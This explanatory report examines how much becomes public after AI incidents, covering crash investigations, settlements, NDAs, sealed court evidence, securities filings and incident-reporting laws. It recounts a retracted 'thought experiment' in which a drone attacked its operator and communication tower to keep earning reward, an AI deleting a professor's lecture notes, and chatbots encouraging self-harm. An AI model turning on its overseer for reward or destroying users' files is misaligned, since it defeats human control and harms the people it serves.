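The NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, came out in February 2023, almost 22 months after the crash. It attributes the crash to excessive speed and the driver's impairment from alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. Reuters reporters Shepardson and Jin added that, according to the agency, the data showed no use of Autopilot at any time while the man had owned the car. The report also found that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact (Fortune, 2023), so the constable had described the position of the bodies correctly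 but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The crash was still serious, but the evidence ruled out Autopilot as a cause. Someone who searched for follow-up in the first three weeks might have found only the constable's version. By three months, they would have found good reasons to doubt it, but not yet the proof that someone was in the driver's seat.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023 (dates from the Air and Space Academy's *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit* page). One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. PolitiFact recounts that he described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone had to destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. In his account, because the drone's training rewarded destroying the sites, it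 attacked the operator who sometimes told it to stop. After more training taught it not to attack the operator, it attacked the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

The Society included the story in its account of the conference, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Screenshots spread on social media, and several news outlets repeated the claim. On 2 June, nine days after the conference closed, the Society updated the page with a notice in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The page is the primary document for both the claim and the correction.

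The fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked the Air Force about the story, and a spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023). Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had carried out and did not learn where the thought experiment came from. It concluded that no evidence remained for the original story, since the only source had withdrawn it.

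The drone correction is weaker evidence than the NTSB had in Texas. The NTSB examined a steering wheel and a data recorder, whereas the correction consists of statements by an officer and his employer, who both had reasons to want the story dropped. Full Fact's conclusion is still sound. If a claim depends entirely on one person's account and he retracts it, suspecting that he was pressured doesn't show that the event took place.

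The delay also affected who was likely to see each correction. The notice about the drone appeared while the story was still spreading, so outlets could add it to articles people were reading. The War Zone, a defence news site, put an update on the same page as its original report. By the time the NTSB made its announcement in October, most people who had followed the Texas crash had probably stopped looking for news about it, judging by the Wikipedia studies.

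### Endings that nobody reports

Both of these stories were dramatic enough for journalists to cover the correction, but minor incidents seldom are. When Claude deleted William Baude's lecture notes, the original story also reported that he got them back. If he had recovered them a month later, a separate article would have been unlikely, and the incident would have looked unresolved although he had lost nothing. Even with the recovery reported, a reader would need other evidence to know whether Anthropic had changed the software.

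A fault that a company quietly corrects and an injury that it settles in confidence can leave the same public record, and some incidents with equally little follow-up have later proved serious. Only a published statement of how the matter ended, or closure, would distinguish the two. But the people who could provide one often have little reason to. Someone who was not harmed has no complaint to take to a journalist, and the company may worry that announcing a repair will remind customers of the fault. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of incidents added since the AIID began tagging official responses had such a response. Some of these only acknowledged the incident, so the share with a closure from the company is probably lower. Because closures are so rare, the absence of one is weak evidence of a hidden injury, unless the company usually publishes them.

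A finding is also more convincing if its publisher would have released a bad result. The NTSB's finding about the Texas crash is convincing partly because the agency also publishes findings that embarrass manufacturers and would have had no reason to hide the use of Autopilot. If a company announces only the investigations that clear it, each announcement may be true, but readers cannot tell how many other investigations it has withheld.

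## Settlements, confidentiality agreements and sealed evidence

Journalists who follow up on an incident may find that the people who know how it ended have agreed not to discuss it. Most product-liability lawsuits in the United States end in a settlement, in which the two sides agree on terms, usually a payment, instead of going to trial. The terms often include a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids someone to reveal specified information. Court orders can also keep much of the evidence secret. How much an outsider can learn depends largely on how far the claim got before it settled.

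### From complaint to dismissal

| Step | What the public can usually see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The allegations and the parties | Redacted passages and the names of children |
| Protective order | The order itself | The documents it covers |
| Exchange of evidence | Disputes that reach the judge | Emails, test results, logs and many witness interviews |
| Motions before trial | Legal arguments and rulings | Exhibits filed under seal |
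| Settlement | A notice that the parties have agreed | The amount and other terms |
| Dismissal | The date the case ended | Whether the defendant changed anything |

The complaint gives only one side's account, but it is often the most detailed account of an incident that the public ever gets. Much less becomes public after that. Before a company hands over internal documents, it usually insists on a protective order, which limits who may see or use them. In discovery, the two sides then exchange evidence, which in an AI case might include chat logs, crash data and engineers' emails. The injured person's lawyers can read all of it but may be unable to warn anyone about what they find. Many protective orders also require them to return or destroy the documents afterwards.

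Discovery material used to be much more open to the public. Claims Journal's *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets*, a Reuters investigation, describes how the lawyer Ron Motley found a publicly filed list of evidence in a New Jersey asbestos case in 1978. The list led him to letters showing that companies had long known of the danger, and within months Congress held hearings on the letters. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a protective order in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, and Justice Lewis Powell wrote that pretrial witness interviews were not public parts of a trial. Since 2000, federal rules have barred parties from filing most discovery material with the court unless they use it in the case.

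A document that a lawyer submits to the court, for instance as an exhibit to a motion, becomes part of the court record, which the law presumes to be open. A judge can seal the document, which removes it from public view, but is supposed to give a reason. If the parties then settle, the seal normally stays. They file a notice that omits the terms and ask the court to dismiss the case. The judge ordinarily does not review the settlement or decide who was right, but many states require a judge to approve a child's settlement, though the amount may still be confidential.

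In West Virginia's 2001 lawsuit against Purdue Pharma over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin, the parties exchanged evidence under a protective order, the judge let them file Purdue's marketing plans under seal without explanation, and the case settled before trial, according to *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019), which the two reporters gave to Congress. The judge unsealed the evidence almost 12 years later, after journalists had published some of it.

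Even a trial does not always make the evidence public. In a 1990s lawsuit over the strength of roofs on General Motors (GM) vehicles, a jury awarded the plaintiff $8.8 million. A lawyer then asked the judge to release GM's test records. The judge refused in 1993, and the records stayed sealed, including about ten exhibits that lawyers had cited openly in court.

### How often judges seal safety evidence

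The argument over court secrecy relied mostly on individual cases like these until Reuters reporters spent several months reading the dockets of 115 of the largest product-liability cases in the federal courts over the previous 20 years. Each was a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles the early stages of many similar lawsuits. Together they covered nearly 250,000 claims of death or injury.

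The reporters found health and safety information under seal in 55 of the 115 cases, or 48%. In 85% of those, judges gave no explanation. According to a Claims Journal article from the same investigation, the protective order in 45 of the 55 cases allowed the parties to mark almost any document as confidential. Lawyers challenged the secrecy of health and safety material in only 23 cases, and judges nearly always refused to unseal it.

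The figure of 55 is probably too low, because the reporters could include a case only if its public documents made clear what the sealed material was about. The cases were also unusually large, and many concerned drugs or medical devices, so 48% is a poor estimate for a lawsuit by one family against an AI company. Reuters also used machine learning to examine 3.2 million federal civil suits from 2006 to 2016, and found sealed material in at least 65% of product-liability cases. This sample is broader, but the measure is weaker because the sealed material could be a patient's medical records rather than a failed safety test.

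The injured people's own lawyers filed most of the sealed evidence. Dozens of them told Reuters that their first duty was to their clients, many of whom had bills to pay and could not wait for a dispute over documents. One lawyer who persuaded a judge to release GM's roof records in 2004 estimated that the effort had cost about $100,000 in staff time. A sealed file therefore doesn't show that the evidence was especially damaging, since it may have stayed sealed only because nobody could afford to fight over it.

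### Claims that never reach a court

A company can also pay an injured person before anybody sues. In that case no complaint, docket or dismissal exists, and an NDA may cover the only people who know. Nobody can count these agreements from public records, but one large hospital system let researchers read its own.

*Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Medical Malpractice Settlements by a Large Academic Health Care System* (Sage, Jablonski and Thomas, 2015) examined malpractice claims that the University of Texas System closed over five years. The system closed 715 claims and paid settlements in 150. Of the 124 agreements that met the study's criteria, 110 (89%) had a non-disclosure clause. The median payment across the 124 was $100,000.

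| What the clause prohibited | Share of the 110 agreements |
|---|---|
| Disclosing the terms and amount | 100% |
| Disclosing that there had been a settlement | 55% |
| Disclosing the facts of the claim | 46% |
| Reporting to regulators | 26% |

The clauses became stricter over time. Only 4 of the 60 agreements from the earlier years prohibited reports to regulators, compared with 25 of the 50 from 2009 to 2012. The health system stopped prohibiting these reports in response to the study. AI companies may write different contracts, and no comparable study of them seems to exist. Still, if a public university with a stated commitment to openness used confidentiality clauses in nine out of ten settlements, a private company's silence about injury claims is very weak evidence that it never received one.

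Arbitration can keep a dispute out of court even when the two sides do not settle. An arbitrator decides the claim, usually because the customer accepted an arbitration clause when buying a product or opening an account. Hearings are private, and the decision usually enters a court record only if one side asks a judge to confirm or overturn it. In 2023, for example, a federal judge in California sent four Tesla owners to individual arbitration. They had accused the company of exaggerating what its driver-assistance technology could do, but had accepted an arbitration clause when they ordered their cars.

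Arbitration clauses generally bind only people who agreed to them, so a pedestrian or another driver can usually still go to court. Children are a harder case. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother said her son lost 20 pounds and cut his arm in front of his family after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She also said the company had forced her claim into arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. Character.AI denied ever asserting that limit in her case.

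Some information about arbitration is public. California requires companies that run consumer arbitrations to publish basic data about each case, including the business involved, the type of dispute, the outcome and any award. An entry might show that a customer won money from an AI company, but not what the chatbot wrote.

### Agreements with employees

An NDA in a settlement usually covers one past dispute. A non-disparagement term in an employment or exit agreement is broader in one respect, because it forbids any criticism of the company. It can deter a former employee from discussing many incidents, including some that no victim or journalist knows about.

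In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise of this kind, which also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

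OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within days and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement term from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the promise had been mutual. Former employees still had a duty to keep confidential information secret. In an open letter that June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that such duties still prevented them from raising concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

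The absence of public criticism from former OpenAI staff was therefore very weak evidence before May 2024. It is somewhat stronger evidence now, since most of them can say they disagree with the company. But someone who knows about an unpublished incident may still be unable to describe it.

### Tesla's driver-assistance settlements

The AIID's entry for Incident 353 does not record how the lawsuit over Jeremy Banner's fatal Tesla crash ended. The trial planned for 2022 never took place. In November 2023, Fortune (2023) still listed the case as pending, with a trial likely in 2024. Later that month, a Florida judge allowed Banner's widow to seek punitive damages, but an appeals court reversed the decision in February 2025. A court filing on 7 July 2025 disclosed a confidential settlement, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025).

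Tesla had settled a case of this kind before Banner's. Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) describes an agreement with the family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018. The agreement became public a day before the trial was due to start. Several more settlements followed Banner's.

| Case | Crash | Settlement became public | Other public evidence |
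|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, Florida | March 2019 | July 2025 | Federal crash investigation |
| Maldonado, California | August 2019 | September 2025 | Complaint and pretrial motions |
| Gardena, California | December 2019 | September 2025 | Case against the driver |
| Story, Arizona | November 2023 | Mid-2026 | Crash videos and a federal defect investigation |
| Mendoza, California | February 2023 | September 2026 | Ruling on Tesla's marketing |

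Jovani Maldonado, 15, was riding in his father's pickup truck when a Tesla on Autopilot hit it from behind. His family sued in 2021. Lawyers were still filing motions about witnesses in September 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*. The case settled about a month before the trial date. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) describes the father signalling and moving right seconds before the collision, and Carscoops adds that Jovani was not wearing a seatbelt. Because the case settled, no jury will decide how much responsibility lay with each driver and how much with Autopilot.

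In the Gardena case, a Tesla ran a red light and hit a car, killing two people in it. The settlement notices in the Maldonado and Gardena cases did not disclose the terms, and they made dismissal depend on "satisfactory completion of specified terms", according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management. The Gardena settlement covered only Tesla, and the trial of the driver and some other defendants was due to continue. Someone who stopped following the case after the settlement could have missed a verdict on those defendants.

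Johna Story had got out of her car to direct traffic around an earlier accident when a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system than Autopilot, struck and killed her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), another Bloomberg report, quotes her daughter's lawyer, who confirmed the settlement and said his client was "happy to put this behind her". Much of the safety evidence was already public. Bloomberg had obtained videos and photographs of the crash through public-records requests, and the road-safety agency NHTSA had begun to investigate how the system performs in glare, dust and fog. The settlement did not end that investigation, which moved to a more detailed stage in 2026.

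The Mendoza case also left a useful public record. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died when his Tesla, on Autopilot at about 70 miles per hour, hit a parked fire truck. His brother was seriously injured. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that in May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed facts, but let the family pursue claims of fraudulent misrepresentation. He found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so he was deciding whether the claim was legally possible, not whether the family had proved it. According to Carscoops, data reportedly showed that Mendoza had kept contact with the steering wheel, and the trial was to begin on 26 October 2026.

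The five settlements came from about two and a half to more than six years after the crashes, so a search two years after any of the crashes would have found no settlement. The OECD's monitor dates its entry on the Mendoza settlement, *Tesla Settles Fatal Autopilot Crash Lawsuit in California* (2026), to September 2026, more than three years after the crash.

### The Character.AI and Google settlement

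Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Google had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology in a $2.7 billion deal. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The Florida notice, quoted by LexisNexis, described a "mediated settlement in principle". JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings, and lawyers for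 the families and for Character.AI declined to comment. Because of the settlement, Garcia's case will not establish whether an AI company is liable for what its chatbot writes.

Outsiders also can't tell whether the settlement made the product safer. Character.AI had announced in October 2025, before the agreement, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The terms might require it to keep that restriction, or they might deal only with money. Steve Levine (2026) reported in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* that the terms were still confidential in June 2026 and that more families were suing.

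Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court application the next day referred to "potential litigation related liabilities", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That phrase could cover settled claims, pending claims or lawsuits not yet filed, so it doesn't show what the January families received.

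Later bankruptcy papers could reveal more. A company in bankruptcy normally has to list its debts and its larger payments to creditors in the previous 90 days. If Character.AI still owed a family money in October, the debt might appear there, unless the court allowed the company to redact it. A payment made in the spring would be too old for the 90-day list. Google or an insurer may have paid instead.

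Government lawsuits and investigations have revealed more than the private settlements. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, in a complaint that accuses its chatbots of encouraging suicide and self-injury. A new filing that October gave examples, as Horwitz (2026) reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes the filing as a newly unredacted version of the lawsuit and says the examples came from conversations in 2025. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour when he tested the service, which may mean that the company had fixed the problem by then, though a few tests by one journalist can't rule out a rare failure.

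The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) shows that the settled lawsuits had consequences beyond the cases themselves. Several states began investigating after the 2024 wrongful-death suit and found possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could remove them. Someone who searched only for news of Garcia's case after January would have missed the states' findings and their warning.

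### What a settlement shows

A company may have good reason to settle a case that it would probably win, although Electrek calls it an admission when Tesla pays to end cases that it cannot get a judge to dismiss. Suppose a family demands $20 million and has a 10% chance of winning at trial. The company's expected loss is $2 million, and if a trial would cost it another $3 million, it saves money by settling for less than $5 million. If the family would spend $1 million on the trial, its expected gain is $1 million, so any settlement between $1 million and $5 million leaves both sides better off.

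Now suppose the family has an 80% chance of winning. The same calculation gives a range of $15 million to $19 million. Both cases settle, and the main difference is the amount, which the parties usually keep secret. If half of all claims are strong, and 90% of strong claims and 70% of weak ones settle, learning that a claim settled raises the probability that it was strong only from 50% to 56%.

Tesla's record fits this reading. It won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, but in the summer of 2025 a Miami jury ordered it to pay $243 million over another fatal crash. The verdict made every later trial look more expensive, whatever had happened in the crash. That could explain some of the settlements since then, but not the Huang and Banner agreements, which came earlier.

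A settlement is better evidence that the matter was serious enough to pursue than that the AI system caused the harm. A family that sued for years, survived attempts to dismiss the case and prepared for trial must have had more than a passing complaint. In the formula, such a lawsuit already counts as a serious development, even if the AI system turns out not to have caused the harm. Public rulings and investigations are a much better guide to the cause than a payment is.

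An NDA doesn't show which side wanted secrecy. Parents may not want strangers to read their child's last conversations or to know that they have received a large sum. They may also need money quickly or be tired of the case. Companies have legitimate interests too, such as protecting trade secrets. A lawyer for Ford told Congress in 1994 that publicising unproven allegations harms defendants and misleads the public. Al Cortese, a lobbyist for companies facing such suits, argued that regulators already had enough power to demand safety information.

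The GM case is a good test of Cortese's argument. GM's tests in the 1980s had linked stronger roofs to less severe injuries, but the company gave regulators partial results to argue that roof strength made little difference. After a judge released the records in 2004, the researcher Paula Lawlor hand-delivered more than 1,000 pages of them to NHTSA. In 2009 the agency doubled the minimum roof strength, which it estimated would prevent 135 deaths a year. It was already considering a stricter rule, so the records may not have caused the change. But GM had evidently not given the agency everything it needed, and the agency told Reuters that safety information from private lawsuits was an important resource.

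Privacy and safety conflict less than this argument implies. A family can keep its payment and medical records confidential without hiding a company's test results. The lawyer Eric Holland negotiated a protective order with Johnson & Johnson that limited secrecy to trade secrets, personal details and similar material. Under that order, internal documents showing that the company's talc had sometimes tested positive for asbestos became public, and scientists then used them in a presentation to the Food and Drug Administration. An AI case could use the same approach, keeping the chat logs private while making the developer's safety tests public.

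### Laws that limit secrecy

The United States has no general ban on confidential settlements. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills to limit court secrecy about public hazards since the early 1990s, but all had failed by the time Reuters examined their history in 2019. The best-known recent federal law on NDAs, the Speak Out Act of 2022, covers only agreements signed before a dispute over sexual assault or harassment, so it would not help a person injured by a car or a chatbot.

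A few narrower laws can apply to AI incidents.

| Law | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act | Voids agreements, and bars court orders, that conceal a public hazard | Somebody has to challenge the secrecy |
| Texas Rule 76a | Presumes court records are open, including some unfiled settlements and evidence about public safety | Does not open the amount paid |
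| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17 | Forbids anyone to use an NDA to stop a person contacting the SEC | Covers possible violations of securities law |
| Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act | Offers rewards to industry workers who report serious vehicle defects | Does not cover other AI products |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation | Does not cover giving them to the press |
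| California's SB 53 | Stops developers of the most advanced AI models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report catastrophic dangers | Covers mainly staff who handle critical safety risks |

Florida's law is among the strongest, and Banner's widow sued in a Florida state court, but her settlement was still confidential. This is consistent with the law, which concerns information about hazards rather than the size of a payment. The law also lets journalists contest an agreement that hides a hazard, but they first need some reason to think it does.

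SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with AI companies than any other law in the table. It sets a high threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who knew that a chatbot had contributed to one teenager's death would probably need to rely on another law, such as California's general protection for workers who report illegal conduct. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act with a broader definition of danger.

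NHTSA tried a simpler solution for cars in 2016, when it recommended that protective orders and settlements include a clause allowing the parties to give it safety information. The recommendation is not binding, but such a clause places little burden on the parties and leaves the family's privacy intact. Like most of the laws in the table, it helps information reach officials but doesn't guarantee that the public will hear it, because officials may have reasons or duties to keep it confidential.

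## What companies disclose and what regulators keep confidential

Companies say little about most AI incidents, even when no settlement or court order stops them. Some tell a regulator more than they tell the public, and the regulator may have to keep the extra information confidential. How much readers can infer from a company's silence depends on how often a company in that position would have published something.

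### Official responses

The AIID's editors began tagging official responses in 2023. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports, attached to 48 of the 962 incidents. The database defines an official response as a proactive, direct acknowledgement by the developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports and found that only five met this definition, so at most five of the 48 incidents had an official response.

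Many of the other reports recorded the reactions of people who were not responsible for the incident. For example, the database has 21 tagged responses for an incident at a New Jersey high school where students circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. These responses cover parents' demands for action, the police investigation and legislators' promises of new laws, but nobody had identified who made the images or which software they used. Among incidents with a tagged response, 29% had no known developer or deployer, compared with 9.4% in the whole database.

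Other tagged reports quoted a company that had answered a journalist or regulator. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of an algorithm that often failed to predict sepsis pointed out that hospitals could adjust it. A company without an official response may still have commented, possibly in the original news story.

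The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. The company behind a security robot that ran into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre published an incident report, and Google published a statement after its Gemini chatbot generated historical images of racially diverse Nazis. In all these cases the company could hardly have denied what happened. The responses promised improvement but did not explain what the companies had learned or would do differently.

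Incidents were no more likely to draw a response when the organisation responsible was known. Those in which one organisation had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of incidents with a tagged response. When a business had deployed a large technology company's language model, Richards and colleagues found no response from the technology company. They also suspect that the victim's status matters, because Microsoft answered harm to Tay's users with a blog post but opened an inquiry within a month when the harm was to another organisation. This comparison covers only a few cases, and they call the evidence tentative.

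Official responses are so rare that the lack of one is only weak evidence of how an incident ended. Suppose companies announced 1% of harmless endings and no serious ones. If the probability that something serious followed was 0.4 before taking the silence into account, it would be only 0.402 afterward.

### Incidents in securities filings

Companies can choose whether to publish a response to an incident, but those registered with the SEC must describe their material risks and can face legal liability for misstating them. Allmendinger and colleagues tested how well these descriptions match the incidents on record. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used a language model to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk. The model's labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

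For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings had named that type of risk beforehand, and whether they named it at the next opportunity afterwards. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 (44.5%) |
| Only after it | 99 (5.2%) |
| Only before it | 7 (0.4%) |
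| Never | 950 (50.0%) |

A company reveals much less by disclosing a type of risk than by disclosing an incident. In January 2023, Microsoft warned in a filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed". That general warning was enough to match an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up during long conversations. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After another 23, they revised a warning to mention the product, technology or harm involved.

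Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as false output, unreliable performance and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but no Alphabet filing before or afterwards mentioned that type of risk.

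To check whether this gap could be a coincidence, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year and repeated the comparison 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data. A likely explanation is that someone injured by a faulty product can sue, whereas damage to public debate seldom gives any one person a claim, so it costs the company little.

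Company size also affects disclosure. An accident that would ruin a small robot maker may be too small for Amazon's investors to care about. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. It was therefore normal for Amazon to leave the bear-repellent accident out of its annual report.

Companies now disclose AI risks more often, but mostly not in response to their own incidents. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. In the first half of 2026, 26% did. The researchers found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at that company. Nearly all the rest followed the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added warnings about AI. A new warning about chatbots is therefore weak evidence of an unpublished chatbot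 incident.

The study's main limitation is that it observed disclosures, not costs, so an undisclosed incident may have had a hidden cost to the company or no cost at all. The researchers therefore do not treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law.

Even when the costs are unknown, a company's failure to report an incident should offer little reassurance. If 40% of the 1,901 incidents, about 760, had a serious development, and all 33 incidents that companies reported were among them, 727 of the 1,868 unreported incidents would still be serious. Learning that an incident went unreported would therefore lower a reader's estimate only from 40% to 39%. For most incidents there is no filing to check, since 6,771 of the 9,001 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which is private, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

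### What reporting laws make public

Some laws require companies to report incidents to a public authority whether or not investors would care. The table shows four of these laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and in some cases the organisations that use them | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or infrastructure disruption | National authorities |
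| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Catastrophic harm, and certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials; from 2027, the public gets an anonymised annual summary |
| New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, from 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced AI models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | State officials |
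| US crash-reporting order | 106 named vehicle makers and operators | Certain crashes during or just after the use of automated driving or driver assistance | 5 days for serious crashes; the middle of the next month for minor ones | Anyone, except for personal details and up to three confidential fields |

Article 55 of the EU Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has a mandate to combine these reports with those national authorities receive, or to publish either set. They add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The EU is phasing in its rules for high-risk systems over several years, so few reports at first would not show that incidents are rare.

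The two state laws cover even fewer incidents, mostly disasters, stolen models and systems that escape their developers' control. California exempts these incident reports from its public-records law, so someone who searches for one today will find nothing even if developers have filed some. The state's annual summary should eventually show whether developers have filed any, but it will be anonymised and may not be enough to identify a particular incident.

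The crash-reporting order from the road-safety agency NHTSA, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), is much more open. It applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. Companies must report the crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle hit someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, which do all of the driving, they must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, and many that only damaged property. The fine for a late, incomplete or false report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

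The agency posts the reports online and adds to them monthly. It lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields on the form: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

The 2025 version of the order also made missing reports harder to interpret. Companies previously had to file a report every month even if they had no crashes, so a missing report showed that a company had missed its deadline. Now that this requirement is gone, a month without reports can mean either that no reportable crash occurred or that the company failed to report one.

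NHTSA also removed the duty to update reports at fixed intervals. A company now has to update a report only if it receives new information, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page says the company does not have to seek that information out. If an injured passenger dies a month later and nobody tells the manufacturer, the public file may continue to show an injury. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, estimates that companies will update about 9% of their five-day reports on driver assistance and 4% of those on automated driving, leaving the rest as first written, usually within days of the company learning of the crash.

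In the same notice, NHTSA left the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It rejected proposals for independent verification of companies' reports, saying verification would delay them and add to companies' work. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints, and investigates some crashes itself. These checks matter because a company can leave important facts out of what it tells a regulator, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after a crash in 2023.

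### Redacted crash reports

The written account is often the only part of a crash report that explains what the car did. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla had withheld this account in 99.9% of its reports on driver-assistance crashes. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total. By Electrek's count, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no written accounts.

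NHTSA's documents confirm that a company may mark its account as confidential, and that the agency then withholds it at least until its chief counsel rules on the request. The agency's page doesn't give redaction rates by company, so the 99.9% is Electrek's own figure. But others can repeat the count, because NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* lists the fixed phrase that replaces each withheld passage in the public data. Electrek says the rate has been the same every year since 2019. The order dates from 2021, so those must be the years when the crashes happened, not the years when Tesla reported them.

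In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had released all 17 of its accounts of crashes involving its automated-driving system, after about a year as the only operator of such a system to withhold every one. Electrek, which is often critical of Tesla, concluded that the system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though it found some worrying. The accounts had all looked equally suspicious while Tesla was withholding them. If a company withholds its account of every crash, the fact that it withheld a particular one is no evidence that that crash was worse than the rest.

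The redactions still keep a great deal from the public. By mid-October 2026, Electrek had matched nine of Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that local media had covered without mentioning driver assistance. It compared the place, month, time, vehicle and outcome, and checked that no other crash fitted. In Moraine, Ohio, a car struck and killed Leonidas Davis, a 55-year-old motorcyclist. News outlets called the car "a sedan", but the matching report describes a Tesla Model X with driver assistance in use.

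None of the nine matches proves that driver assistance caused a death. The order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if the driver tried and failed to switch it on. The withheld account might show that the driver had taken over well before the impact. But someone who read only the local news would not know to ask about an AI system, and a database built from that coverage would probably not list the crash.

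NHTSA can read the accounts that the public cannot. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 510 Tesla incidents reported under the order between August 2022 and August 2023. It relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, along with videos and data logs for some crashes. A blank field in the public file therefore doesn't mean the regulator knows nothing or has lost interest.

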